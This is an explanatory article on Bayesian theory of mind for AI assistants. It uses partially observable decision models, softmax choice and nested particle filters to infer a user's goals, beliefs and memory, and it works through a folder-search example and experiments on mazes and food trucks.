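# Inferring what kind of user an AI assistant is helping: Bayesian theory of mind with partially observable decision models

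## The problem and the concepts it needs

Bayesian theory of mind is a method for working out what a person wants and believes from what the person does. It comes from cognitive science, where researchers use it to model how people understand one another. The same mathematics is useful to people who build software assistants and helping robots, because if an assistant can tell what its user wants and what the user has got wrong, it can choose help that fits. The method models the user as a planner, someone who picks actions to reach a goal given what they believe, and is used to work out which goals and beliefs would have made the observed actions likely.

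Inferring a person's goal and beliefs from an action is hard because many combinations of the two lead to the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who walked to the campus library one Sunday and found the door locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been nearly certain it was closed and needed the book badly enough to go anyway. Or, if he was carrying a book due the next day, he may have known the library was closed and gone to use the night drop box.

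Someone who met Harold on his way and wanted to help would have to do something different in each case. If he is mistaken about Sundays, he needs to hear the opening hours. If he is desperate for the book, he already suspects the library is closed, and another copy would help him more. If he is returning a book, he needs no help, and turning him back may get him fined.

### Theory of mind, types and Bayes' rule

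Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone in order to explain and predict what they do. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, credit the term to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 work and illustrate it with an office scene. A colleague walks towards the kitchen carrying a mug, and an onlooker infers that she wants coffee and believes there is some. The inference is just as good if the onlooker knows that the coffee has run out, as long as he keeps his own knowledge separate from hers.

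Psychologists test for this ability with the Sally–Anne task, which Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the toy to a box, and a child who has watched all this is asked where Sally will look. A child who answers "the box" has given the toy's actual location instead of where Sally believes it is. According to Mao and colleagues, children begin to grasp false beliefs at around three or four, and the ability becomes fully stable only at five or six. An assistant is in the child's position when it has access to facts its user lacks.

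A user's *type* is everything fixed but hidden about them that shapes their actions: their goal, their starting beliefs, their memory, and how reliably they choose the best action given their goal and beliefs. The term comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 and 1968 showed how to analyse games of incomplete information by giving each player a hidden type and the other players probabilities over it. The type includes only the user's starting beliefs because later beliefs change as the user observes more. An assistant that has the starting beliefs right and knows what the user has seen since can work out what the user believes now.

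Write θ for the type and a for an observed action. Before seeing anything the assistant assigns each type a prior probability P(θ). After seeing the action it applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

The sum runs over all the types θ′ that the assistant considers, and dividing by it makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. The term P(a | θ) is the *action likelihood*, the probability that a user of type θ would take this action in this situation. The left-hand side is the assistant's *posterior*. A type gains probability when the action is more likely under that type than under the others on average, and the size of the gain also depends on the type's initial probability. The rule can assign probability only to types included in the sum.

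*Inverse planning* derives action likelihoods from a model of planning. For each candidate goal and set of beliefs, the model predicts the actions a sensible person would take, and Bayes' rule uses these predictions to infer the person's goal and beliefs from their actions. The likelihoods could also be estimated by counting how often people with each goal have taken each action, but that takes a lot of data and gives no guidance in situations nobody has recorded. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared inverse planning with people's judgements about animated dots moving through small mazes. They allowed for some error in the dots' choices by using softmax choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but not certain.

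In one of the mazes, a wall with a gap in it stands between the dot and three possible goals. When the dot went round the wall, the 16 participants judged the goal just beyond the gap to be less likely, well before the dot was near any goal. They inferred this because a dot heading there would have taken the short cut through the gap. The planning model reproduces their judgement because it includes the route the dot didn't take.

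### The user as a planner with limited information

In the mazes the dot could see everything. Harold could not, and neither can most people looking for a file. The standard model for their situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a model of choosing actions over time without seeing the full state of the world. It has these parts, with a person at a computer as the example:

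- **States**, s: the ways the world might be, such as which folder holds which document and which folder is open.
- **Actions**, a: what the person can do, such as open a folder or run a search.
- **Transitions**, T(s′ | s, a): the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- **Rewards**, R(s, a): how good it is to take action a in state s. Finding the document earns a reward, and each click costs a little.
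- **Observations**, o, with probabilities O(o | s′, a): what the person sees after acting. A hurried reader may miss a file that is there.
- **A discount**, γ, between 0 and 1: a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its value now.

The person's aim is to make the expected total of discounted rewards as large as possible. Since they cannot see the state, they have to act on their *belief*, written b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state. After taking action a and seeing o, they move to a new belief b′:

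b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [ Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] / P(o | b, a)

The person first predicts and then corrects. The sum in the square brackets is the predicted probability of each new state, given the old belief and the action. The correction multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of seeing o in that state, so states where o is more likely gain probability relative to the others. The divisor is the overall probability of seeing o, and it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

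In the Harold example, suppose he starts out 90 per cent sure that the library is open. From across the lawn, he sees that the lobby is dark. In this invented case, the lobby is dark on one in ten open days and nine in ten closed days. The library does not open or close while he walks, so the prediction step changes nothing. The correction step multiplies 0.9 by 0.1 for "open" and 0.1 by 0.9 for "closed". Both come to 0.09, so Harold now thinks the library is equally likely to be open or closed. Whether he keeps walking depends on how much he wants the book, so an observer who sees him walk on learns something about his beliefs and desires jointly, but not about either one alone.

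The POMDP approximates how people's actions depend on both what they see and what they want, and the approximation may be good or bad. It does not assume that the students on the lawn actually do this arithmetic.

### Two planners

An assistance problem has two planners, which are uncertain about different things. The user doesn't know some fact about the world and learns about it by looking. The assistant may already know that fact, but it doesn't know what type of user it is helping and has to learn this from what the user does. The assistant therefore has its own decision problem, the *assistance POMDP*, in which the user's type is part of the hidden state and the user's actions are among the observations.

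*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes the assistant's task as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal the user might have. Each episode starts in one of these problems, and the assistant cannot see which. If it knew, it could work out the best help. Because it doesn't, it needs the whole history of the user's actions, any of which may carry evidence about the goal. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) also models the user's biases, using one set of hidden parameters for them and another for what the user wants. In that paper the assistant can only give advice and the user can do something else, so the assistant must also predict how each kind of user would respond to the advice.

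Papers in this field often use "belief" for both the user's probabilities and the assistant's. To avoid confusion, it is safer to keep "belief" for what the user thinks about the world and "posterior" for what the assistant has concluded about the user. *Assisted Perception* (2020) shows why the distinction is useful. In that paper, the user estimates the state of the world differently from the assistant and acts badly as a result. The assistant shows the user an altered observation, chosen to make the user's belief match the assistant's own estimate of the state. To choose that observation, the assistant needs a model of how the user's belief responds to what they see.

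A subtler mistake is for the assistant to count its own behaviour as evidence about the user. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has not moved so far and concludes that the user must have a goal for which no help is needed. The remedy is to treat the assistant's actions as interventions from outside: they change the situation in which the user acts, but they are not themselves a sign of what the user wants. (The user may also be forming beliefs about the assistant, which adds a further layer.)

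### A contract in the Archive

A small example puts these pieces together. A user has two folders, Inbox and Archive. The assistant knows that a certain contract is in the Archive. It sees the user open the Inbox. It considers three types, with these invented numbers:

| Type | Goal | Starting belief about the contract | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed contract seeker | Find the contract | 0.9 on the Archive | 0.5 |
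| Misinformed contract seeker | Find the contract | 0.9 on the Inbox | 0.2 |
| Mail reader | Read new mail | Plays no part | 0.3 |

For both seekers, the remaining 0.1 goes to the other folder. They want the same thing and differ only in where they think it is. The misinformed seeker would welcome a hint about the Archive, but the mail reader would find it an interruption. If the informed seeker opened the Inbox, they either made a mistake or decided to rule it out first, and will most likely get to the Archive without help.

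Before the user does anything, the informed seeker is the most probable type. Opening the Inbox would be odd for that type but natural for the other two, so it makes the informed seeker less probable. How much less depends on how likely each type is to open the Inbox, and estimating that requires a model of how each type chooses.

### How two lines of work met

Attempts to infer a software user's needs are older than inverse planning. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that Microsoft researchers began in 1993. It used signs such as a sudden pause or a search through several menus to update the probabilities of about 40 problems that an Excel user might be having. The researchers relied on experts' judgement to link needs to behaviour and did not model how users plan.

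Their preparatory studies revealed a hazard that remains today. Human experts in another room watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. When the advice was wrong, users often took it seriously and started trying the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as confirmation that they had guessed the user's goal correctly, and carried on. The Office Assistant that shipped in 1997 was a reduced version that kept no lasting profile of the user, did not reason about competence, and offered the results of its inference only when the user asked for help.

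Cognitive scientists studied how people make such inferences. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed inferring goals by inverting a model of rational action, and their 2009 maze experiments supported the idea quantitatively. The 2011 paper added beliefs by modelling the observed person as a POMDP planner. Sixteen participants watched a simulated student walk around a campus looking for lunch and rated what the student wanted and had expected to find. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student always knew where everything was, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. The study was small, and Baker and colleagues left out the trials that stopped midway, which had confused many participants. Still, the drop from 0.76 to 0.11 is hard to attribute to noise, since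 a model that doesn't allow for false beliefs can predict little about what people believe. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) developed the approach further in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

In 2007, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published a first version of their assistance model, under the same title as the later journal article. It too assumed a roughly rational user, but its purpose was to help that user. In the 2014 article, 12 computer science students played two simple games with the assistant, and they needed less than half as many actions as the best unaided play would have taken. A third test, close to the contract example, used records of 810 real requests over 226 folders. The assistant suggested folders for opening or saving a file, and a simulated user took a suggestion whenever it shortened the path. The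 average request took 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for the existing purpose-built tool.

That model leaves out the misinformed seeker. Fern and colleagues let the user's actions depend on the goal and the true state of the world, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Such an assistant could learn that a particular user tends to open the Inbox when looking for contracts, but it would have to treat this as a habit, because the model cannot represent a mistaken belief that a few words could correct. Work in robotics made the same simplification. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), a robot helps a person whose goal it does not know and treats that person as a noisy planner. The follow-up, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), assumes that only the goal is uncertain. *NOPA* (2023), on helpers in simulated homes, still described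 it as common for work on assistance with unknown goals to assume that both parties can see the whole world.

More recent work models the user's own limits. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the user has limited memory, and the assistant can do nothing, suggest an action, or remind the user of something they have forgotten. The assistant needs a model of what the user remembers to make an informed choice between a suggestion and a reminder.

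## Choosing the user types and modelling how each would act

In the contract example, the assistant has three types and a prior for each, but to apply Bayes' rule it also needs the probability that each type would open the Inbox. A planner only finds the best action for each type. If the assistant gave that action probability one and every other action zero, a single slip of the mouse would permanently rule out the user's true type.

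### Turning a planner into an action likelihood

Softmax choice leaves room for slips. For a user of type θ with belief b, it sets the probability of action a to

P(a | b, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(b, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_θ(b, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the user. Q_θ(b, a) is the *action value*, the total reward the user can expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly the user favours actions with higher values. It can be the same for everyone or differ from type to type.

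Suppose that each click costs 1 and that a contract seeker goes on until they have found the contract, so that only the number of clicks matters. The informed seeker puts 0.9 on the Archive. If they open it first, they expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 clicks, and if they open the Inbox first, they expect 1.9. The action values are therefore −1.1 and −1.9. For the misinformed seeker the two values change places. The mail reader needs one click if they go straight to the Inbox and two if they open the Archive first. The formula then gives these probabilities of opening the Inbox:

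| Type | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed contract seeker | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| Misinformed contract seeker | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.9997 |
| Mail reader | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.99995 |

If β is too low, the assistant learns slowly, and at 0 it learns nothing from the click because every type clicks at random. If β is too high, the assistant draws strong conclusions from too little evidence. At 10, one click nearly rules out the informed seeker, who may have just missed the folder they were aiming for.

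The probability of each choice depends only on the differences between action values, multiplied by β. Multiplying every reward and penalty by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so values of β from two papers are comparable only if both papers measure reward on the same scale. Pöppel and Kopp, for instance, set β to 1.5 and measured value by the distance left to walk. *More Than Irrational* uses τ in place of β. In its equations, a large τ makes the user choose more carefully, but according to its appendix, a large τ makes the user more random, so a reader cannot safely convert its settings to values of β.

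Finding the action values takes the most computation, because the assistant has to solve a planning problem for every type. Ying, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use a shortcut for a puzzle in which a player looks for keys hidden in boxes. They list the states the player thinks possible, find the shortest path to the goal in each, and average the path lengths, weighted by the player's belief. Shortest paths are easy to compute when the state is known. But this average assumes that the player will know the true state after the next step, so it gives no value to a detour made only to gather information. This would matter in a case that Baker and colleagues describe, where a walker who wants to know what is behind a wall may do best to go and look through a window first. A full POMDP planner can predict that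 detour.

### Goals, beliefs and lines of sight

Almost every model of a user includes a goal. To test what else an observer's model needs, Baker and colleagues (2017) removed parts of it and measured how much worse it matched people's judgements.

In the food-truck task, a hungry student leaves an office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campas has two parking spots, and a building hides the far one. In one scene, the student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected a Mexican truck in the far spot, although none appears in the scene.

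The full model reaches this conclusion by the same procedure it uses for every scene. It works out what is in the student's unobstructed line of sight from each point, updates his belief about the trucks, and predicts his next step using softmax choice, with a small penalty for each step. It then applies Bayes' rule over a grid of possible likings and starting beliefs. Sixteen people from a university subject pool viewed 73 such scenes and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had first expected in the far spot.

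A second experiment, with 176 people recruited online, reversed the task. Participants knew that the walker preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and had to infer where the three carts stood from the walker's route. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. When the walker looked north, went on to the west and then came back to eat in the north, most participants inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan cart was in the west but closed.

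Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three rivals. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings, on scenes held back from the fitting:

| Model | What it leaves out | Likings | Starting beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | Ignorance and false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | The effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
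| MotionHeuristic | Mental states altogether | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out beliefs also made the model worse at judging preferences, as one would expect if people infer the two together. Including effort was just as necessary, because if walking takes no effort, a long detour is no evidence that the student hoped to find something at the end of it.

A rival model, MotionHeuristic, only registers which truck the student moves towards, yet it matched people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model did. However, it had ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions fell into two clusters, whereas people's ratings varied smoothly. In the second experiment it did much worse than the full model, even with 48 weights. The full model's correlation of 0.91 for likings is also weaker evidence that it captures fine detail than the number of scenes suggests, because the 73 scenes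 fall into seven kinds. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for the kind of scene, the model's predictions for individual scenes had no detectable relation to the ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07).

The study is good evidence that people read others roughly as inverse planners would, at least when someone is walking towards food. It doesn't show that those readings are accurate, because the walkers were drawings with no real beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenes that made no sense as the behaviour of a rational walker. They chose β to match the observers' ratings, so the best value, 2.5 in the first experiment, describes the reliability that people expect of a walker. That value also depends on the rest of the model, and for TrueBelief it was 9. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume rationality even in settings where others do not plan well, in which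 case an assistant that copied human observers would make the same mistake.

An assistant needs a model that fits what users do, and the mazes of Pöppel and Kopp are more useful for this. They collected 687 routes from about 120 people, who each steered a figure to an exit on a screen in six mazes, two in each of three conditions. In the first condition, people saw the whole maze and their exit. In the second, they saw the maze and four exits, but not which was theirs until it came into view. In the third, they saw the exit but only the walls close to them. More than 83 per cent of routes were at most a fifth longer than the shortest possible when people had full information, but fewer than 8 per cent were when they had to find out which exit was theirs. In one version of the fourth maze, people took on average 8 per cent more steps than necessary with full information and 154 per cent more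 when they had to search for the exit.

These people took extra steps because they were searching, not because they had become careless. A model that doesn't represent their beliefs can fit those steps only by lowering β. It would then treat a competent person who lacks a fact as incompetent, and would predict wandering even after the person had found the exit.

Models usually assume how well the user sees rather than inferring it. Pöppel and Kopp's formula allows for unreliable sight, but they assume sight is perfect. That assumption is stronger for a screen than for a maze, because a user can overlook a file in plain view.

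### A user who forgets

Users make some mistakes because they forget facts they once knew. The simulated user in *More Than Irrational* makes such mistakes even though it plans as well as its memory allows. It moves through a T-maze, a standard test of working memory. It starts in a hallway with a room at the bottom that contains an object, such as a ball. Each of the two arms at the top ends in an object, one of which matches the object in the room. Reaching the matching object earns a reward that shrinks with time, and reaching the other earns nothing. The user sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it, so it has to look in the room and remember the object.

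At every step the model goes through the same stages.

1. The user adds what it now sees to its memory.
2. Each stored sighting of the object is then lost with a fixed probability, the *decay rate*, and a blank takes its place.
3. The user works out its belief from the memory that remains. It has to go back over the whole remembered history each time, because losing an old sighting changes what it should conclude about the present. The ordinary one-step belief update would keep the conclusion after the evidence for it had gone.
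4. The user chooses an action by softmax, using action values for a planner with this decay rate.

In the last stage, the researchers trained a separate plan for each decay rate, so each type of user behaves distinctively because it has in effect adapted to its own forgetfulness. With a decay rate of 0, the user takes one step down, sees the ball and goes straight to the right arm. At 0.4, a single sighting has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22 chance of surviving three steps, so the user stays near the ball to see it several times before leaving. At 0.7, it sets off, loses the memory before the turn and goes back to check. At 1, it would forget the ball immediately after seeing it, so it saves time by skipping the room and picking an arm at random.

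An observer who ignored memory would probably call the third user indecisive and the fourth lazy. Lowering β would not reproduce either user's behaviour, because a low β spreads errors over all the user's choices, while memory decay sends the user back to a particular room at a particular moment. This difference gives an assistant some chance of inferring the decay rate from the user's actions.

All of this was simulated, and the researchers chose the four routes as examples of each level of decay. They acknowledge that their form of memory loss is probably too simple for realistic users. The model also assumes that users know how forgetful they are, so it does not cover someone who overrates their memory, takes one glance, walks to the junction and only then realises they have forgotten what they saw.

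### Advice and habits

A type can also include how the user responds to help. In *More Than Irrational*, the user follows a suggested action only when the entropy of its own softmax action probabilities is above a set threshold, and otherwise ignores the suggestion. The entropy measures how uncertain the user is about what to do, and it is high when the probabilities are nearly equal. The user always believes a reminder, however, and puts the lost sighting back into memory.

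The misinformed contract seeker is fairly sure that the contract is in the Inbox. Under this rule, the surer they are, the more likely they are to reject advice to open the Archive, so the users who most need the advice are the ones who turn it down. Telling them where the contract is would change their belief and therefore their action. The rule is plausible, but the researchers assumed it without testing it on people. It uses one threshold for all users and leaves out people who follow advice out of deference or dismiss a reminder because the last one was wrong. An assistant could treat the threshold as another hidden part of the user's type, but it could learn the threshold only by offering advice.

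Habit is harder to model. Cruickshank, Shillcock and Ramamoorthy, in *Predicting actions using an adaptive probabilistic model of human decision behaviours*, point out that computer interfaces often allow several equally good ways to do something, and that each person settles on a few of them through repetition. Softmax choice gives equally good actions equal probability. If copying by keyboard and copying by menu take the same effort, it predicts that every user will use each about half the time, but in practice one person always uses the keyboard and another always uses the menu. The assistant should infer nothing about a user's goal from a habitual choice of the menu over the keyboard. The model can account for habit by giving each user a small bonus for actions familiar to them, or by learning their preferred methods from their history.

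### Types found in demonstrations

In the work described so far, a researcher chose the types in advance. In robotics, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, learned them from data instead. In their main task, a person placed three screws and a robot drilled them. During training the two swapped roles, so that each of 18 people could show when they would like the robot to drill. This produced 54 sequences of actions.

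The method describes each type by a table of the probabilities that one action follows another. It starts with random tables, assigns each sequence to the table under which it is most likely, recalculates each table from the sequences assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Nikolaidis and colleagues ran this 20 times for each number of types from two to ten. They chose among the results using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. The penalty for extra parameters is heavy here because, with ten possible actions, each further type adds 90 probabilities to estimate.

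The algorithm found two types of user. One group wanted all the screws in place before any drilling began, and the other wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was in. An expert who sorted the people by hand called the groups "safe" and "efficient", and the algorithm agreed with the expert in 96.5 per cent of cases when assigning people it had not been trained on. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to work out what the robot should aim for with each type. This method looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be good.

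The type became the hidden variable in a *mixed-observability* Markov decision process, a POMDP that separates the parts of the state the robot can see, such as which screws are in place, from the parts it cannot. This saves a great deal of computation because the robot has to keep probabilities only for the hidden part. In simulations based on the recorded data, the robot did about as well as one using an expert's hand-written model. When the simulated person placed screws in an unexpected order, its reward also fell less than that of an earlier method that learned only from that person's demonstrations.

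Clustering suited this task because people differed mainly in one preference and showed it openly. That preference was about the robot's actions, so identifying a person's type was enough to determine how the robot should help. When users differ in their starting beliefs, however, a method that groups them by what they do may well put together users who need different help, such as the misinformed contract seeker and the mail reader, who both open the Inbox. A hand-written type can separate them because it includes the reason for the action, and a planner can work out what a user with that reason would do, even in a folder structure for which there are no demonstrations. But hand-written types cover only the reasons that a researcher or, more recently, a language model has proposed.

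### When a simpler model is enough

The number of user types grows quickly when they include beliefs. Pöppel and Kopp calculated that a walker in one of their mazes could have about 10^78 different beliefs about where the walls were. They kept only two, in which the walker either knows the maze or assumes that every square not yet seen is open. Combined with 24 possible arrangements of the exits and four possible goals, these two beliefs gave their full model 192 combinations.

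They compared it with three simpler models, one for each condition, that assumed the walker already knew the exits, the walls or both. A model's score for a route is the sum of the negative log probabilities it gave to the steps the person took, so lower is better. In mazes that people could see completely, the simplest model averaged 13.8 and the full model 29.1. When people could see only nearby walls, the matching simple model also scored better, with 42.3 against 53.1. When people were searching for the right exit, the full model was slightly better on average, with 48.9 against 50.9, although the matching simple model did better on 58 per cent of the routes. Each simple model did badly when its assumption was false. For example, the simplest one scored 75.4 on people searching for their exit.

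Pöppel and Kopp concluded that the full model is too flexible to make strong predictions, because nearly any step makes sense under some combination of goal and beliefs. In the fully visible mazes, however, the full model scored 15.3 worse than the simplest model, and flexibility alone can't explain a gap that large. The simplest model's assumption about beliefs is one of 48 that the full model contains. If the full model had started with equal probabilities and updated every combination of goal and beliefs together, it could have scored worse by at most the logarithm of 48, which is about 3.9. The rest of the gap probably comes from how they built the full model. It treats goals and beliefs as independent, and it rules out arrangements of the exits using only what the walker has seen. It doesn't use where the walker chose to go, which discards much of the evidence that inverse planning is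 supposed to use.

Their own proposal was to start with the simplest model and add up how surprising the person's steps were. When the total passes a threshold, the program scores all three simple models on the route so far and switches to the best one. This switching model had the lowest average score overall, 34.2 against 43.7 for the full model, and took 2.6 milliseconds per route instead of 33. Its score includes some hindsight, because it rates the whole route with the model the program ended with, including steps taken before the switch. In live use, the predictions for those steps would have been worse.

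The time saved would matter more for user models with more parameters. Modelling the forgetful user in *More Than Irrational* took 11 separately trained plans just to cover decay rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the researchers had also tried ten values each for the starting belief and β, training in the same way could have taken 1,100 plans.

How much detail is worthwhile also depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only offer to open a folder, it gains little from knowing whether a user has forgotten the contract's location or never knew it, because the offer is the same. If it can also give reminders, the distinction matters. A simple model is enough when the users it groups together would receive the same help and respond to it in the same way. An even simpler model saves computation but may leave out the user's actual type.

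### Where the prior comes from

Most of these studies start with equal or nearly equal probabilities. Baker and colleagues spread the prior almost evenly over grids of preferences and beliefs, Pöppel and Kopp gave equal weight to every goal and belief, and *More Than Irrational* does the same for the 11 decay rates. The simulated users in *More Than Irrational* came from the same even distribution, so the prior was correct by construction. It may not match real users, because it seems unlikely that as many people forget everything instantly as forget nothing.

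An even prior also depends on how the designer lists the types. Ying and colleagues list the possible starting beliefs by dividing a fixed number of tokens among the possible states, where each token represents an equal share of the player's confidence. If a key may be in any of three boxes and there are three tokens, there are ten ways to divide them. Three put every token on one box, six split them two to one, and one puts a token on each box. An even prior over this list would make a player who is certain of some box three times as likely as a player who has no idea, even though the designer never chose that ratio. The list also grows quickly, reaching 1,540 entries with three tokens and 20 possible states.

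Records of earlier users can supply better starting probabilities for goals, because a finished task usually shows what the person wanted. Nikolaidis and colleagues asked each new person for three demonstrations, which the robot used to calculate starting probabilities for that person's type, but few people would give demonstrations to an office assistant.

Beliefs leave less evidence, but a person's history with a program gives some idea of what they expect to find in it. *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption* applies this to software that rearranges its menus to save the user time. The disruption depends on how strongly the user believed a function was in its old place and on how far they now have to search for it. Someone who has opened the same menu every day for years will go there first after the change. An assistant that knows this history can give the misinformed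 type a high prior for that person and a low one for a newcomer.

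## Updating the probabilities as the user acts

We can now apply Bayes' rule to the contract example. When the user opens the Inbox, the prior times the likelihood at β = 2.5 is 0.060 for the informed seeker, 0.176 for the misinformed seeker and 0.277 for the mail reader. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.513, gives the posterior.

The user then types a search query. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that either seeker would do this with probability 0.7 and the mail reader with probability 0.2. The assistant repeats the calculation, with its posterior from the first action as the new prior:

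| Type | Prior | Likelihood of opening the Inbox | Posterior | Likelihood of searching | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed contract seeker | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Misinformed contract seeker | 0.20 | 0.881 | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Mail reader | 0.30 | 0.924 | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The most probable type changes with each action. After the search, the user probably wants the contract, because the combined probability of the two seekers has risen from 0.46 to 0.75. Both seekers were equally likely to search, so the misinformed one is still about three times as probable as the informed one.

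Multiplying likelihoods like this assumes that the model captures everything that connects one action to the next, and habits violate that assumption. Suppose an informed user always opens the Inbox first, and does so on three occasions when looking for a document in the Archive. The assistant would treat this one habit as three independent slips and multiply the odds in favour of the misinformed seeker by about 400.

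Later evidence can also overturn an early conclusion, and it should do so easily if the early evidence was weak. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time* (Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, 2024) gives the example of Janice, who takes tea on two days when the coffee is on a higher shelf. On the third day both are within easy reach, and she takes coffee. Her earlier choices were weak evidence of her taste, because someone who disliked climbing would have taken the tea even if she preferred coffee.

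One experiment tested whether people reason like this by showing ten participants five pictures of each of eight robots driving to one of two charging stations. One robot kept choosing the red station, which was always nearer, until the last picture revealed that it preferred the blue one. A model that used each posterior as the next prior accounted for 78 per cent of the variance in the participants' average ratings, without being fitted to them. Its inferences were more cautious than the participants', though, and nobody had to act on the inferences.

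### When the user's belief is hidden too

The likelihoods of searching in the table are assumed values. A full model would derive them from what the user believes after looking in the Inbox. If users overlook one file in ten, a misinformed seeker who sees no contract there lowers the probability that it is in the Inbox from 0.9 to 0.47, and an informed seeker lowers it from 0.1 to 0.01. If the assistant knows what was on the screen and that the user saw no contract, it can work out one current belief for each type and continue updating as before.

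This stops working when the user may have forgotten some of what they saw. After 20 sightings of an object, any of which the user may have forgotten, there are more than a million possible memories. Each memory leads to a belief, which gives a probability for the next action. To compute the exact likelihood of that action, the assistant has to average these probabilities over all the possible memories, separately for each user type. *More Than Irrational* gives the complexity of exact inference as the number of states to the power t, times t factorial, where t is the number of steps so far, which comes to about 36 quadrillion for ten states and ten steps.

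A *particle filter* avoids this by keeping a limited number of weighted samples, called particles, each of which is a complete guess at everything hidden. When the user acts, the filter advances each guess one step and multiplies its weight by the likelihood of the action under that guess. Weighted counts of the particles then approximate the probabilities.

Sometimes one layer of particles is enough. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tutor whose particles are possible settings of a learner's fixed parameters. The learner's effort changes over time, but each particle has its own value for effort, which the model updates at each step. The starting weights for a new learner come from predictions based on historical data.

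### Samples within samples

Forgetting is random, so a single running value won't do for a forgetful user. Two users with the same decay rate can look at the same ball and reach the junction of the T-maze with different memories. The method in *More Than Irrational* is therefore a *nested particle filter*. Its outer particles are possible decay rates, and each of them has its own set of inner particles, which are possible memories of a user with that decay rate. For each new action, the filter does the following:

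1. It adds the latest observation to every inner particle and lets the memory decay at random, at the rate of the outer particle it belongs to.
2. It works out the belief that a user with this memory would have.
3. It looks up how likely a user with this belief and decay rate would be to take the action that the user actually took.
4. It multiplies the weight of the inner particle by that likelihood. The weight of each outer particle is multiplied by the weighted average of the likelihoods within it, and all the weights are then rescaled to add up to one.

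In an invented example, two decay rates, 0.4 and 0.7, are equally probable so far, and each has four equally weighted memories. When the user is at the junction, three of the four memories for rate 0.4 still contain the ball, but only one of the four for rate 0.7 does. The user then turns back towards the room. Someone who remembers the ball is assumed to do this with probability 0.05, and someone who has forgotten it with probability 0.6. The average likelihood is therefore 0.19 for the lower rate and 0.46 for the higher one, so their probabilities go from 0.5 each to 0.29 and 0.71.

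The inner weights change too. The user's turn raises the probability that they had forgotten the ball from 0.5 to 0.92. An assistant that can give reminders needs this probability as well as the decay rate, because even a person with a good memory may have forgotten the ball this time.

The third step has to be fast, so the researchers trained the 11 plans beforehand. They considered using particle Markov chain Monte Carlo instead, which tries new parameter values as it runs, but each new value would have required training a new plan. The drawback of their choice is that the filter can only consider decay rates for which a plan already exists.

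They tested the filter on simulated users over 100 steps, spread over several attempts at the maze, with every decay rate and five random seeds. The average gap between the posterior mean and the true decay rate ended at 0.0087, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the gap after one step, it had fallen by 90 per cent after 45 steps and by 95 per cent after 78. Since the candidate rates were 0.1 apart, the filter must usually have put nearly all its weight on the right one. In a run with a true rate of 0.4, it hesitated for a while between 0.4 and 0.6, because users with these rates often act alike, and then settled on 0.4. (More data doesn't always resolve such a tie.)

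The algorithm performed well, but the simulated users came from the same family of models that the filter assumed. Their forgetting matched the filter's model exactly, they followed the plans it had stored, and their true decay rate was always on its list. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the method would work with people. Even 45 steps amounts to four or five attempts at the same maze, and few office tasks are repeated so exactly.

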